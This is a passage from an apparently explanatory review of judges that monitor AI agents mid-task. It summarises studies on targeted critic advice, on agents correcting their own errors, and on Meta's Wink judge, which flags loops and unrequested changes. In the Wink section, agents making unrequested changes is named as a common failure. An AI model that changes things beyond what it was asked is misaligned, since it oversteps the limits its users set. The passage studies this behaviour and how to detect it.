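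The agents also needed different advice. On web research questions, the small agent benefited most from suggestions to search for specific evidence, because it tended to stop too early. Qwen3.8-27B benefited most from being told to answer with what it had already found, and a generic request to reconsider would have encouraged the opposite.

Other successful critics also gave the agent specific feedback. AdaPRA's judge reported faults it found in the agent's files. The small trained critic in *Steer, Don't Solve* gave advice about strategy, which improved the success rates of six coding agents by 5.6% to 16.0%.

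### Errors that agents correct on their own

A warning can be unnecessary even when the judge has found a real error. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,403 errors made by computer-use and web agents, and found that the agents corrected 725 of them without help. They corrected 55% of errors on desktop tasks, typically within two steps, and 33% on web tasks, typically within three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 66% of its errors on desktop tasks, compared with 46% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

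This makes frequent or delayed warnings, such as those from Pydantic's background judge, less attractive, especially for capable agents. But waiting also has drawbacks, because some corrections took dozens of steps and almost half the errors remained.

A judge could try to predict which errors will persist. Duan and colleagues gave a prompted model up to five recent steps ending at the error, and it identified 44% to 57% of the errors that the agent would not fix, depending on the agent. A method that also learned from earlier runs identified 59% to 75%. Duan and colleagues did not test whether intervening only when an error is predicted to persist improves the results.

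The best evidence from everyday use comes from *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which tested a prompted judge on a coding assistant with thousands of users at Meta. The judge looks for four common problems, including loops and unrequested changes, and sends the agent guidance about the one it finds. A language model reviewed 5,194 runs with one intervention and concluded that the agent had recovered in 91% of them. The guidance may not have caused these recoveries, because agents often recover without it, and Nanda and colleagues noticed that some of it arrived after the agent had already recovered.

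Their 15-day randomised comparison is more informative. With the judge switched on, the share of tool calls that failed dropped from 5.29% to 5.07%, agents used 5.3% fewer tokens per session, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. These improvements are modest but statistically significant, and they show that live feedback from a prompted judge can help in practice. The comparison did not measure whether the agents completed more tasks correctly.
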